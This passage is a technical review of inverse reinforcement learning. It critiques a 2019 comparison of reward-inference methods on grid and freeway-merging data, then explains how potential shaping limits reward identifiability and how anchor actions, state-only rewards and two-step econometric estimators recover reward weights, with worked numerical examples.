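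### The weight on the blue cells

The experimenters knew that the expert was avoiding blue, so the blue weight is a direct check on the inferred reward. These are the average weights in the grid:

| Method | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Colour 3 | Colour 4 | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No slipping** | | | | | |
| Q-averaging | 152 | 92 | 1,526 | 152 | 0.03 |
| Q-softmax | 18 | 12 | 110 | 18 | 0.02 |
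| Model-based | 43 | 33 | 54 | 54 | −49 |
| Relative entropy | 0.9 | 28 | 40 | 45 | −3.1 |
| **10% slipping** | | | | | |
| Q-averaging | 228 | 90 | 158 | 3,369 | 151 |
| Q-softmax | 30 | 11 | 18 | 225 | 11 |
| Model-based | 94 | 87 | 93 | 95 | −72 |
| Relative entropy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Without slipping, Q-averaging and Q-softmax both gave blue the lowest weight, probably because neither algorithm ever changed the blue weight while the other weights went up. Jain and colleagues say that the methods learned to give blue the lowest weight, but its spread is close to that of random starting values. The blue weight has a standard deviation of 0.56 under Q-averaging and 0.60 under Q-softmax, while random starting values between −1 and 1 would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.58.

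This is an inference, but it follows naturally from Jain's thesis, where the algorithm updates Q-values only for recorded state-action pairs. If the expert never enters a blue cell, the blue feature is zero in all of those pairs, so the blue weight doesn't affect any Q-value and its gradient is zero.

When slipping was possible, the expert sometimes slid into blue cells by accident. Q-averaging gave blue a weight of +151, almost as high as colour 3's and higher than colour 2's, whereas the model-based method gave it −72. A robot pursuing the Q-averaging reward could choose to drive through the cells its teacher was trying to avoid.

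Jain and colleagues blame the lack of a transition function and of non-expert trajectories. The treatment of unrecorded actions could also have contributed. If their Q-values stay at zero, the fit can make the recorded actions look better than the unrecorded ones by raising the reward of any cell the expert visits. That would explain why every colour in the recordings, including blue, received a positive weight.

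Another warning sign is that Q-averaging gave the most weight to a different colour in each version, although the expert's task was the same. Colour 3 had ten times the weight of any other colour without slipping, and colour 4 had more than 14 times the weight of any other with slipping. The model-based method gave colours 3 and 4 nearly equal weights in both versions.

Relative entropy IRL had the worst log-likelihood in both versions, but it correctly gave blue a negative weight each time. In the version with slipping, the method with the best log-likelihood got the sign of the blue weight wrong.

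### What the freeway weights show

On the freeway, Q-averaging gave average weights of 2.01 for safety, 1.86 for travel time and 0.15 for getting ahead of a truck. Jain and colleagues had expected travel time to have the largest weight, since they chose drivers who accelerated often. They conclude that even these drivers preferred to stay safe. Travel time did have the largest weight in 40% of the trials, and those trials had slightly higher log-likelihoods, around −1,890.

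This is weak support for any conclusion about safety. With β = 0.01, losing a reward of 2.01 for accelerating too close to the car ahead directly reduces the odds of accelerating by only about 2%. The effect on later rewards could add to this reduction, but a typical probability of 20.6% makes strong preferences of any kind unlikely.

The truck weight is even less informative. It averaged 0.15 under Q-averaging and −0.12 under Q-softmax, with standard deviations of 0.55 and 0.67. If the freeway runs also started with weights between −1 and 1, the algorithms may have barely changed this one. Under relative entropy IRL the weight was 15.89, which indicates a strong preference for getting ahead of trucks. Jain and colleagues prefer their own methods' results because these had higher log-likelihoods, and conclude that the recordings contain too little evidence of such a preference. But relative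 entropy IRL compares the 12 drivers with a sample of other drivers, so its result could reflect a real difference that the 12 trajectories alone don't reveal.

### Problems with the comparison

The log-likelihoods measure how well each method fits the demonstrations it learned from, so a method can score well by memorizing which actions appear in which states. On the freeway, there were about as many recorded actions as possible states, so a table of past actions could have fitted the data very well and still been useless for a new driver. Q-averaging is especially prone to this problem if recorded actions gain an advantage only because the values of unrecorded actions stay at zero.

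Removing repeated trajectories from the grid data also changed what the likelihood measures. If the expert takes one route nine times and another once, the full data show a clear preference for the first, but the two routes look equally popular once the repeats are removed.

Each method also had its own rule for turning a reward into predictions. Q-averaging assumed random later choices, Q-softmax and the model-based method assumed Boltzmann choices, and relative entropy IRL was scored with an optimal policy. In the three-state example with θ = 2, an expert who chooses L 75 times out of 100 gives a log-likelihood of −57.7 under averaging and −56.5 under the Boltzmann mean, even though the reward is the same. A difference between two methods' scores therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one found a better reward.

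The scoring also put relative entropy IRL at a disadvantage. Its formula uses the exponential of total reward, which amounts to β = 1, but the experimenters scored it with β = 0.01. Suppose its reward gives one of four moves a Q-value 2 higher than the others. The predicted probability of that move is 71% with β = 1 but only 25.4% with β = 0.01. The low β could explain why relative entropy IRL did no better than chance in the slippery grid, where its weights were all 2 or less. Fitting one scaling factor for its weights before scoring would have been fairer.

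The model-based method had the opposite advantage in the grid, where it knew T exactly, but its freeway model was very poor. For unseen states, the experimenters estimated transitions by applying the middle value of each action to the middle of each interval. With the intervals in Jain's thesis, hard braking changes A's speed by about 0.8 feet per second in a tenth of a second, but leaving even the narrowest speed interval requires a change of 1 foot per second. The distances also change too little in one frame to leave their intervals.

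In those states, every action therefore leads back to the same state, so the future has no effect on the predicted choice. Jain and colleagues conclude that model-based methods are unsuitable for complex problems where only trajectory data are available. Their test supports only the narrower conclusion that this model was unsuitable. They could have estimated a better one from all 260 trajectories.

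None of the experiments tested a fitted policy by running it in the environment, although other researchers had already done this kind of test. As Jain's thesis notes, Boularias and colleagues judged relative entropy IRL by the policies its rewards produced, and Ratia and colleagues measured how much true reward their learned policies collected. Arora and Doshi's survey, which shares an author with the 2019 paper, recommends comparing the true values of the learned and expert policies and testing on withheld trajectories. Both tests were possible in the grid, where the experimenters knew the task and the transitions.

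### Earlier tests in the thesis

Jain's first grid experiment used β = 10 and ten trajectories from an agent that moved at random. Q-averaging scored −9,171 and the model-based method −24,143, which Jain presents as a significant improvement. But a randomly moving agent has no preferences to find, and setting every weight to zero would correctly give each move a probability of 25%. Zero weights would score as badly as −9,171 only if the trajectories averaged about 660 moves each. Unless they were that long, both methods did worse than zero weights would have.

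Jain also fitted all 260 freeway trajectories, where Q-averaging scored −47,195 and the model-based method scored −51,055. A more useful test used three subsets of drivers, each chosen for one behaviour: driving safely, accelerating to save time, or responding to a merging truck. In each subset, both methods gave the highest weight to the corresponding feature.

This was the closest the experiments came to checking the freeway weights against known behaviour. The first two results are encouraging, although Jain selected the drivers using much the same behaviour that the features measure. The truck result is harder to believe. In the thesis, the truck feature equals 1 whenever the merging vehicle is a truck. A's actions can't change the vehicle's type, so the feature should add the same amount to the Q-value of every action and have no effect on A's choices. The high truck weight therefore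 suggests a fault in the Q-values rather than a preference.

### Why averaging scored higher than softmax

Jain and colleagues expected Q-softmax to perform best, because with a high β it is closer to the standard assumption that the expert will choose the best action later. But they had to use a low β to stop the gradients from exploding. They suggest that Q-softmax's gradients then kept the feature weights close together, and that this constraint prevented a better fit. They think Q-averaging could do well because it only has to provide a plausible estimate of each action's value, while gradient ascent on the weights does the optimization.

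Later work on random policies gives the second idea some support. He et al. found that, in a small tabular environment, choosing the action with the highest Q-value under a random policy produced the same best sequence as Q-learning. But they already had the reward and only needed to rank actions.

The idea that Q-softmax keeps the weights close together explains less. Excluding blue, the largest weight in the grid without slipping is 17 times the smallest under Q-averaging and 9 times under Q-softmax. The two methods differ much more in the overall size of their weights, since Q-averaging's largest weight is about 14 times Q-softmax's. With β fixed, smaller weights make the predictions less decisive, which lowers the score when the expert is consistent.

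Q-softmax may therefore have done worse mainly because its weights stopped growing too soon. Stalled runs explain only a small part of the gap. Without them, the estimated scores in the grid without slipping are still −26.7 for Q-averaging and −37.3 for Q-softmax, a gap almost as large as before. Alternatively, Q-softmax's updates may have become unstable. Its largest weights were 110 and 225, large enough for Q-values in the same state to differ by more than 100, and beyond that difference convergence is no longer guaranteed with β = 0.01. Longer runs with a better stopping rule would help to separate these explanations.

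### How later work tests rewards

Later IRL papers, including *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) and *A Novel Variational Lower Bound for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), cite the 2019 method. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also uses NGSIM recordings, and fits a maximum entropy model to 35 randomly selected trajectories. Besides the log-likelihood, it reports how far the learned policy's feature totals are from the human driver's and how closely the predicted trajectories resemble the real ones.

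Simulated data allow a stricter test, because the experimenter knows the true reward. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) uses a version of Rust's bus-engine problem and compares each estimated reward with its true value. With 50 trajectories, for example, three methods estimate a true reward of −3 as −2.88, −2.90 and −3.11. The same comparison in the 2019 grid would have shown the error in the blue weight.

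Researchers have also moved towards other algorithms for model-free estimation. In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust discuss estimators that combine two-step methods from econometrics with temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. They see these estimators as a promising way to connect IRL with dynamic discrete choice.

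## Ruling out rewards that fit equally well

Simulated tests compare an estimated reward with the true one. This comparison is fair only if a single reward explains the expert's choices. Without further assumptions, infinitely many rewards explain them, even if the analyst has unlimited data and knows the transition function T exactly.

### What choices reveal

With the inverse temperature β set to 1 from here on, taking logarithms of the Boltzmann policy gives

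log π(s, a) − log π(s, a') = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a')

If driver A brakes lightly 60% of the time and holds her speed 30% of the time, the Q-value of braking lightly is higher than that of holding speed by log 2, or 0.69. The two Q-values could be 1.69 and 1, or 100.69 and 100. We can infer the differences between a state's Q-values from her choices there, but not their level.

The level matters because it feeds into the Q-values of every earlier state. An analyst can raise it in one state and hide the change by lowering the rewards for getting there. To do this in general, take any function Φ of the state and change the reward to

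R'(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s, a, s') Φ(s')

This is *potential shaping*, and Φ is the potential. Kang gives a short proof that it leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged under the soft Bellman equation. Try Q(s, a) + Φ(s) as the new Q-function. Every Q-value in s' then rises by Φ(s'), so their log-sum-exp, V(s'), rises by Φ(s') as well. The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation becomes

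R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s, a, s') Φ(s') + γ Σ_s' T(s, a, s') [V(s') + Φ(s')]

The two sums containing Φ(s') cancel, leaving Q(s, a) + Φ(s), as required. The equation has only one solution, so this is the new Q-function. All the Q-values in a state shift by the same amount, Φ(s), so the choice probabilities don't change.

Adding Φ(s') to every Q-value in s' also raises their plain average and their Boltzmann-weighted mean by Φ(s'). Q-averaging and Q-softmax therefore have the same ambiguity.

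The converse holds too: potential shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves all the choice probabilities alone. Since Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(s, a), the soft Bellman equation rearranges to

R(s, a) = log π(s, a) + V(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s, a, s') V(s')

Two rewards that produce the same policy can differ only through V, and the difference between their V's is a potential. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved it for the entropy-based version in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). They also showed that, for a given policy, any function of the state can serve as V, and each choice of V determines exactly one reward.

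In the merging model, the reward consists of 6,250 numbers. The choice probabilities supply only 5,000 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 1,250 of the reward's numbers free, one for each state.

### The log-probability reward

Setting V to zero everywhere gives R(s, a) = log π(s, a). This reward fits the expert perfectly, and we can write it down without knowing T or learning anything about what the expert is trying to achieve.

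Consider again the expert in the three-state example who follows the soft Bellman equation with a weight of 2 on the feature. She chooses L, the only action that can lead to B, 74% of the time and takes the feature on 88% of visits to B. All four of these rewards predict exactly those choices:

| Reward | L | R | Take | Leave | Either action in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's own | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
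| Log-probability | −0.30 | −1.34 | −0.13 | −2.13 | −0.69 |
| Leaving assumed to earn 1 | −0.72 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average assumed to be zero in each state | 0.36 | −0.36 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The expert chooses L only to reach B, but the log-probability reward makes L itself worth 1.03 more than R and gives B no value.

This matters if the environment changes. If L and R swapped destinations, the expert would choose R 74% of the time. But under the log-probability reward, V is zero in every state whatever the transitions are, so the model would still predict that the expert chooses L 74% of the time.

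The log-probability reward is still useful for comparing policies in the original environment. Potential shaping adds the potential of the starting state to every policy's expected total, so it cancels when one total is subtracted from another. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026), the log-probability reward therefore gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as T and γ stay the same. In the example, always choosing L and then taking the feature is worth 1.44 under the expert's own reward, and always choosing R is worth 0. Under the log-probability reward, these values become −0.52 and −1.96, which are also 1.44 apart.

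Both rewards also predict the same response to losing an option: if the expert could no longer take the feature, the probability of L would fall from 74% to 38%. An analyst doesn't need to choose between the rewards to answer questions like these.

### Restricting the reward to a few features

To find out what the expert wants, the analyst has to add an assumption. The most common one is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. The merging model then has three unknown weights and 5,000 independent choice probabilities, which looks like more than enough information. But counting isn't sufficient, because the choices depend on the weights only through

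Σ_k θ_k [ψ_k(s, a) − ψ_k(s, a')]

where ψ_k is the discounted count of feature k. To check whether the weights have a unique answer, build a matrix with one column per feature. In each state, pick a reference action and give every other action a row containing its feature counts minus those of the reference action. The choices determine the weights only if the rank of this matrix equals the number of features. This *rank condition* follows from the logit form that Rawat and Rust give for linear rewards.

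If the rank is lower, some combination of weight changes affects no choice. Every such combination is potential shaping, so the rank is the same whichever later policy the analyst uses to compute the counts.

Some of these combinations are easy to spot. If the merging model had one feature for each of the five actions, raising all five weights equally would not change the predicted behavior. The combination is harder to spot when driver A's features include both her present distance to the car ahead and her expected distance one step later. With γ = 0.99, a driver who puts a weight of 1 on the present distance behaves exactly like one who puts a weight of 0.99 on the later distance. Their total discounted rewards differ only by the starting distance, which neither driver can change.

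The three-state example can show the same problem. Give the analyst three features: taking the feature in B, being in B at all, and choosing L. If the later policy is always to take, the matrix is

| | Taking in B | Being in B | Choosing L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L minus R, in state A | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Take minus leave, in state B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The row for C contains only zeros, so the rank is two, one less than the number of features. Raising the weight on being in B by 1 and lowering the weight on choosing L by 0.72 doesn't change the choices, so the analyst can't tell whether the expert likes being in B or choosing L.

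Removing either feature restores full rank, but the fit assigns the whole effect to the other. If the analyst removes the wrong feature, the predictions will be just as good, but the conclusion will be false. Observing the same expert in an environment where L rarely leads to B would help. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant.

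Feature counts estimated from real data are noisy, and the noise will usually give the matrix full rank even when the true rank is lower. The smallest singular value is a safer check than the rank. It measures how strongly the Q-value differences respond to the combination of weights that affects them least. If it is close to zero, the data barely constrain that combination.

### Anchor actions

Economists usually fix the level by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state, the *anchor action*. Kang's example from the bus-engine problem is replacing the engine, whose cost the analyst takes as given. In the study of serialized fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, a reader who stops reading earns zero reward. For the merge, anchors would supply the 1,250 missing numbers.

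Writing a_s for the anchor in state s, Kang recovers the reward in three steps:

1. Use the choice probabilities to find how far each Q-value is from the anchor's: Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_s) = log π(s, a) − log π(s, a_s).
2. Find the value of each state by solving V(s) = R(s, a_s) − log π(s, a_s) + γ Σ_s' T(s, a_s, s') V(s'). Everything here except V is known, and the equation has a unique solution.
3. Compute Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(s, a), then subtract the discounted value of the next state to get R(s, a).

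In the three-state example, the anchors are R, leaving, and one of the actions in C, each with a reward of zero. The second step gives V(C) = 0.69, V(B) = 2.13 and V(A) = 1.34 + 0.9 × 0.69 = 1.96. Taking has a Q-value of 2.13 − 0.13 = 2, which is also its reward because the episode ends there. L has a Q-value of 1.96 − 0.30 = 1.66. This equals the discounted value of the state L leads to, so L's own reward is zero, as it should be.

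Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalization rather than a restriction, because the model can still fit any set of choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust warn that it is "far from innocuous". The disagreement is mostly about purpose. An anchor never harms the fit, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the anchor is right.

The third row of the table of rewards shows the effect of a wrong anchor. The analyst assumes that leaving earns 1 when it really earns 0. The estimated reward for taking rises to 3, and the estimate for L becomes −0.72. A mistake about one action in B makes the expert appear to dislike a different action in A.

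In a task that never ends, getting the anchor's reward wrong by the same amount in every state is harmless, because it only adds a constant to all the rewards. The error is a problem when the anchor's true reward varies between states, as it seems to for all five of A's actions. For example, holding her speed may be pleasant on a clear road and frightening when the car ahead is close.

The anchor also has to be common enough in the data. If the expert chooses it in a state with probability 0.01 but the analyst records it twice in 100 visits, the estimate of −log π(s, a_s) is too low by 0.69. The second step then carries this error back to earlier states. Neural estimators that rely on anchors have the same problem.

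### A known average reward

Van der Laan and colleagues show that the analyst doesn't need to know the reward of any single action. It is enough to know, for each state, the average reward g(s) that some reference policy ν would earn there. Averaging the formula for R over that policy's actions gives

V(s) = g(s) − Σ_a ν(s, a) log π(s, a) + γ Σ_a ν(s, a) Σ_s' T(s, a, s') V(s')

This again has a unique solution, which determines the rewards as before. If ν always picks the same action in a state, that action is an anchor. If ν picks every action with equal probability and g is zero, the rewards in each state must add up to zero.

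Requiring the rewards to add up to zero avoids having to choose an anchor, but it is still an assumption about the expert. It implies that every state offers the same average immediate reward. In the example, the true rewards for taking and leaving average 1. Forcing the average to zero changes them to 1 and −1, and the expert then seems to get 0.72 more immediate reward from L than from R.

Measured rewards are a better basis for g. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that an analyst may have separate data that records the rewards of actions drawn from ν, and can then set g to their average in each state. The recorded rewards must be in the same units as the Q-values. If drivers rated manoeuvres out of ten, the analyst would need to know how many units of reward one point equals.

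### Rewards that depend only on the state

Adversarial IRL instead lets the reward depend on the state but not on the action. Potential shaping can then produce another allowed reward only if, in each state s, Φ(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s, a, s') Φ(s') is the same for every action. If only constant potentials satisfy this condition, the choices determine the reward up to an added constant.

For environments without randomness, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced the method, gives the condition that chains of links must connect all the states. Two states are linked if the expert could reach either from the same starting state.

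A chessboard fails this condition if the agent has to move to a neighbouring square at every step. Every move changes the colour of the agent's square, so no link joins the two colours. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 10 from every black one would not change any of the agent's choices. An agent that starts on white gains 9 and then loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 one step later, whichever way it goes. Letting the agent stay put on even one square would link the colours and remove the ambiguity.

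When outcomes are random, links between states are not enough to rule out shaping. Suppose one action leads to X or Y with equal chance, and the other always leads to Z. All three states are linked, but raising the potential of X by 1 and lowering that of Y by 1 leaves both actions' expected potentials unchanged. This shaping can't be detected unless choices elsewhere distinguish X from Y.

Cao and colleagues therefore replace the links with the exact condition that if, in each state, a potential's expected next value is the same for every action, the potential must be constant. They add that the 2017 paper doesn't state precisely what role the choice of actions plays, and that its result fails under some interpretations. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes cases where the original condition holds but the reward can't be recovered, and proposes a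 condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead.

Even when these conditions hold, the adversarial algorithm may not find the reward. Kang's proof also requires training to reach its ideal end point, where the learned function equals log π(s, a) for every transition. The learned function includes the potential of the next state that occurred, but log π(s, a) doesn't depend on which one occurred. With random transitions, exact equality may therefore be impossible.

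State-only rewards have an advantage over anchors because the data can disprove the assumption. For the merge, 1,250 state values would have to fit 5,000 differences in log-probability, which is impossible for most sets of choices. The assumption fails in the three-state example. Both actions in B end the episode, so a reward that ignores actions predicts that the expert takes the feature half the time, but the true figure is 88%. The assumption also suits driver A poorly, since her safety and travel-time features both depend on her actions.

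### Ambiguity and missing data

More data can fill gaps in what the analyst has observed, but it can't remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. In the matrix with three features, the second row would be missing if the recordings never reached B, and the analyst couldn't distinguish taking the feature from merely being in B. A few recordings that reach B would supply that row. But even with the complete matrix, the analyst couldn't distinguish being in B from choosing L, so no number of recordings would resolve that ambiguity.

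An analyst can therefore compute the rank twice, once using every state and once using only the states in the data. If the rank is too low even with every state, the analyst needs another assumption or another environment. If it is too low only for the recorded states, more recordings will help. The first calculation needs feature counts for states the expert never visited, which require either a transition model or transitions from other people. Such transitions might also have helped with the blue cells that the expert in the grid never entered.

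Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, find the same division in a setting without a Boltzmann policy. They assume only that each demonstrator's expected total reward is within a stated distance of the best possible, and keep every reward consistent with all the demonstrators. They prove that this set shrinks when a new demonstrator is close enough to optimal and visits unseen state-action pairs. But no amount of data rules out a constant reward, because all behaviour is optimal under it.

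### When the expert's beliefs are wrong

The formulas for recovering the reward all contain T, so using real transitions in them assumes that the expert forecasts correctly. Economists call this assumption *rational expectations*, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. It is easy to overlook in a model-free method, where T does not appear explicitly and there is no obvious place to enter a different belief.

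Suppose the expert in the three-state example thinks L leads to B only 50% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. With a reward of 2 for taking the feature, she chooses L 66% of the time instead of 74%. An analyst who uses the real transitions and the correct anchors will fit her choices perfectly by giving L a reward of −0.39.

Restricting the reward can sometimes reveal the mistake. If only taking the feature can earn a reward, her choices imply a weight of 1.36 in A and 2 in B. The analyst can tell from this mismatch that something is wrong, although a missing feature could also cause it.

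The tennis study that Rawat and Rust cite, which Rust co-wrote, provides a real case. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied professionals' choice of serving to the receiver's left, right or body. If both players used the best strategies against each other, every serve strategy would give the server the same chance of winning the game, since otherwise the server would switch to a better one. Anderson and colleagues tested this prediction and rejected it. They also calculated each server's best response, which for most elite servers would win significantly more often than the strategy they actually use.

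If the servers want to win and act on their beliefs, those beliefs must be wrong. An analyst who assumed the servers' beliefs were correct would have to conclude that they prefer to serve in less successful directions.

Other evidence suggests that the best players make smaller mistakes. In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to the equilibrium prediction. Women's were somewhat further from it, and higher-ranked players' were closer than lower-ranked players'.

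Asking experts about their beliefs may not solve the problem either. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the targets college players named with where their serves were centred and with the best target given each player's accuracy. The players named targets that were more aggressive than the best ones, but their serves were centred much closer to the best targets. An analyst who relied on what the players said would have overestimated how badly they were aiming.

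## Fitting the weights from logged transitions in two steps

When the features satisfy the rank condition, only one set of weights fits the expert's choices. Q-averaging does not find those weights because it assumes the expert will act at random after the present choice. The recordings show what the expert actually did later. In 1993, the economists V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used this kind of information to avoid solving for Q again at every trial set of weights.

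### Using the expert's own later choices

The first step estimates the expert's policy, for example by counting how often she takes each action in each state. The second step uses this estimate, π̂, as the fixed later policy μ when calculating the discounted feature counts ψ_k(s, a).

These counts don't yet give the right Q-values. Under the soft Bellman equation, the value of the next state is the log-sum-exp of its Q-values, which is higher than their average under the expert's policy. The gap is easy to calculate. Since Q(s', a') − log π(s', a') equals V(s') for every action, averaging over the expert's actions gives

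V(s') = Σ_a' π(s', a') Q(s', a') − Σ_a' π(s', a') log π(s', a')

The last term, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the expert's choice in s'. It is zero if she always does the same thing and log n if she picks evenly among n actions. Economists interpret it as the average benefit she gets from her preference shocks, because she tends to take an action when its shock is favourable. The discounted total of these entropies is

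c(s, a) = γ Σ_s' T(s, a, s') Σ_a' π̂(s', a') [−log π̂(s', a') + c(s', a')]

With β = 1, the choice probabilities are then

π_θ(s, a) = exp(Σ_k θ_k ψ_k(s, a) + c(s, a)) / Σ_a' exp(Σ_k θ_k ψ_k(s, a') + c(s, a'))

This is the same logit as before, with a known number added for each action. Its log-likelihood is still concave, and we only need to compute the counts and corrections once. Economists call it a *pseudo-likelihood* because the later choices come from π̂ rather than from the weights being tested.

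The three-state example can now be finished. The expert follows the soft Bellman equation with a true weight of 2, and takes the feature on 88% of visits to B. The feature count for L is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.881 = 0.634, and the count for R is zero. The entropy of her choice is 0.365 in B and 0.693 in C, so

c(A, L) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.365 + 0.2 × 0.693) = 0.388

c(A, R) = 0.9 × 0.693 = 0.624

The entropy correction for L relative to R is therefore −0.236. She chooses L 74% of the time, which means log-odds of 1.032, and

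θ = (1.032 + 0.236)/0.634 = 2.00

Random continuation gave a weight of 2.87, and using the right counts without the entropy correction would give 1.63. Her choices in B also imply a weight of 2, so fitting all the choices together no longer requires a compromise between different weights.

Small errors in the estimated policy barely change the estimated weight. If the analyst thinks the expert takes the feature 80% of the time, the count falls to 0.576, but the correction shrinks to −0.139 and the estimated weight is 2.03. The errors nearly cancel because the expert's policy maximizes the sum of expected reward and entropy, and small changes to the policy near that maximum barely change the sum. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proved in 2002 that, with discrete states, errors in the choice probabilities have no first-order effect on the weights. Errors in the transitions don't cancel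 this way. If the analyst thinks L leads to B 70% of the time instead of 80%, the estimate is 2.23.

Two-step estimates can still be badly biased in small samples, where π̂ may be far from the true policy. Aguirregabiria and Mira address this by computing a new policy from the fitted weights and repeating the second step. If the analyst has only the choices in A and starts by assuming random behaviour in B, the first estimate is 2.87, as with Q-averaging. That weight implies that the expert takes the feature 95% of the time. Repeating the second step with this policy gives 2.03, and one more round gives 2.00.

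### Estimating the counts from recorded next states

The recursive equations for ψ_k and c still contain T. Researchers usually estimated T first, and some then used the estimate to simulate the expert's future. *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (2026) combines this simulation with reinforcement learning. Adusumilli and Eckardt (accepted at the *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) instead work directly from the recorded sequences (s, a, s', a'). The recorded next state and action are a random draw from the distribution that the recursions average over.

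In a small problem, this is counting. Suppose that in 1,000 recordings the expert chose L 737 times, reached B on 590 of those occasions and took the feature on 519. The count for L is 0.9 × 519/737 = 0.634. This doesn't require estimating the 80% chance of reaching B, though doing so would give the same answer, because 590/737 × 519/590 is also 519/737. In their 2019 draft, Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that the two answers always match when the states are discrete and every state-action pair has its own estimate. Their method has an advantage only when there are too many states to count each one separately.

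For those problems, they approximate each feature count by a weighted sum of *basis functions*, ψ_k(s, a) ≈ Σ_j ω_j b_j(s, a). In the merge, the basis functions might be the distance to the car ahead, its square, and the product of each with an indicator for braking. The coefficients ω_j come from the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = φ_k(s, a) + γ ψ_k(s', a') − ψ_k(s, a)

This is the difference between a forecast and a revised forecast made one step later. For the true counts, it averages zero after every state and action. The linear method chooses the coefficients so that δ averages zero over the data when multiplied by each basis function. If b is the column of basis functions and ᵀ turns a column into a row, the solution is

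ω = [mean of b(s, a) (b(s, a) − γ b(s', a'))ᵀ]⁻¹ × mean of b(s, a) φ_k(s, a)

Each feature has one such system of equations. Another system, with −γ log π̂(s', a') in place of φ_k(s, a), gives the entropy correction. Each system has only as many unknowns as there are basis functions, so a computer can solve it almost instantly.

The logit also requires counts for the actions the expert did not choose. Adusumilli and Eckardt assume that every action has at least some minimum probability in every state, so a large enough data set contains them all. If driver A never brakes hard, a basis function for hard braking is zero throughout the recordings, and the equations have no unique solution. Dropping that function gives them one, but this assumes that hard braking has the same consequences as some other action.

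### Estimating the counts by repeated regression

Choosing basis functions is difficult when the state has many variables. Adusumilli and Eckardt therefore offer a second method, *approximate value iteration*, which turns the problem into a series of ordinary predictions:

1. Start with a guess for every count, such as the feature's average in the data divided by 1 − γ.
2. For each recorded transition, look up the current estimate for the next state and action, and multiply it by γ.
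3. Train a regression to predict that number from the present state and action, then add the present feature. The result is the new estimate.
4. Go back to step 2, about 20 times in all or until the estimates settle.

The regression can use any standard prediction method, including neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The same procedure also produces the entropy correction.

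Their error bound has one part from the regressions and another from the starting guess, whose error is multiplied by γ at each update. After 19 updates, as much as 38% of the starting error could remain with γ = 0.95, and 83% with γ = 0.99. The error usually shrinks faster than this, especially the part that matters for comparing actions, but an analyst with a high discount factor shouldn't rely on the default of 20. Starting from the linear method's estimates would also help.

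### Protecting the weights from errors in the first step

Flexible regressions need a lot of data to become accurate, and errors in the counts directly cause errors in the weights. For example, if a regression smooths too much and estimates the count for L as 0.60 instead of 0.634, the estimated weight rises to 2.11.

The temporal-difference errors contain evidence of this mistake, because they no longer average zero. Adusumilli and Eckardt use them to adjust the logit's gradient. For one feature, each recorded transition contributes

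ψ(s, a) − Σ_a' π_θ(s, a') ψ(s, a') + λ(s, a) [R(s, a) + γ (Q(s', a') − log π̂(s', a')) − Q(s, a)]

and the corrected weight makes these contributions add up to zero. The first two terms are the usual gradient. The square brackets contain the temporal-difference error of the whole Q-function, calculated with the uncorrected weight. The multiplier λ(s, a) is the effect that such an error has on the gradient:

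λ(s, a) = −[ψ(s, a) − Σ_a' π_θ(s, a') ψ(s, a')] + γ × (average λ of the preceding state and action)

This recursion runs backwards in time because an error in one state's Q-value affects the Q-values of the states that lead to it. The same regression methods can estimate the recursion's solution, using the preceding state and action in place of the next ones.

In the example, the temporal-difference error after L averages (0.634 − 0.60) × 2.11 = 0.072. The multiplier for L is −0.60 × (1 − 0.737) = −0.158. Averaged over all the choices in A, the correction is 0.737 × (−0.158) × 0.072 = −0.0084. To offset it, the model has to predict L 72.3% of the time, slightly less than the 73.7% of the time the expert chose it. The corrected weight is (0.961 + 0.236)/0.60 = 1.995. The correction makes the fit to the choices slightly worse but removes nearly all the error in the weight.

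The remaining error depends on products of the first-step errors, so first-step errors of around 0.1 leave an error on the order of 0.01. If the first-step errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of people recorded, the error in the weights shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, which ordinary confidence intervals require. The proof also relies on *cross-fitting*, in which the analyst splits the data in half, uses first-step estimates from each half to fit the weights in the other, and averages the two results.

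### Tests on simulated firms

Adusumilli and Eckardt tested the methods on simulated firms that decide each period whether to operate in a market. A firm's profit depends on its productivity and four other continuous variables, and it pays an entry cost if it was out of the market in the previous period. There are seven weights to estimate, and γ is 0.95. Each of the 1,000 simulated data sets covers 3,000 firms over two periods.

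The table shows the sum of the mean squared errors of the seven weights. The Euler-equation method, which Aguirregabiria and Arvind Magesan developed, applies here because a firm controls only one state variable, its previous decision. The frequency-count method divides the continuous variables into high and low values and then applies the standard two-step estimator.

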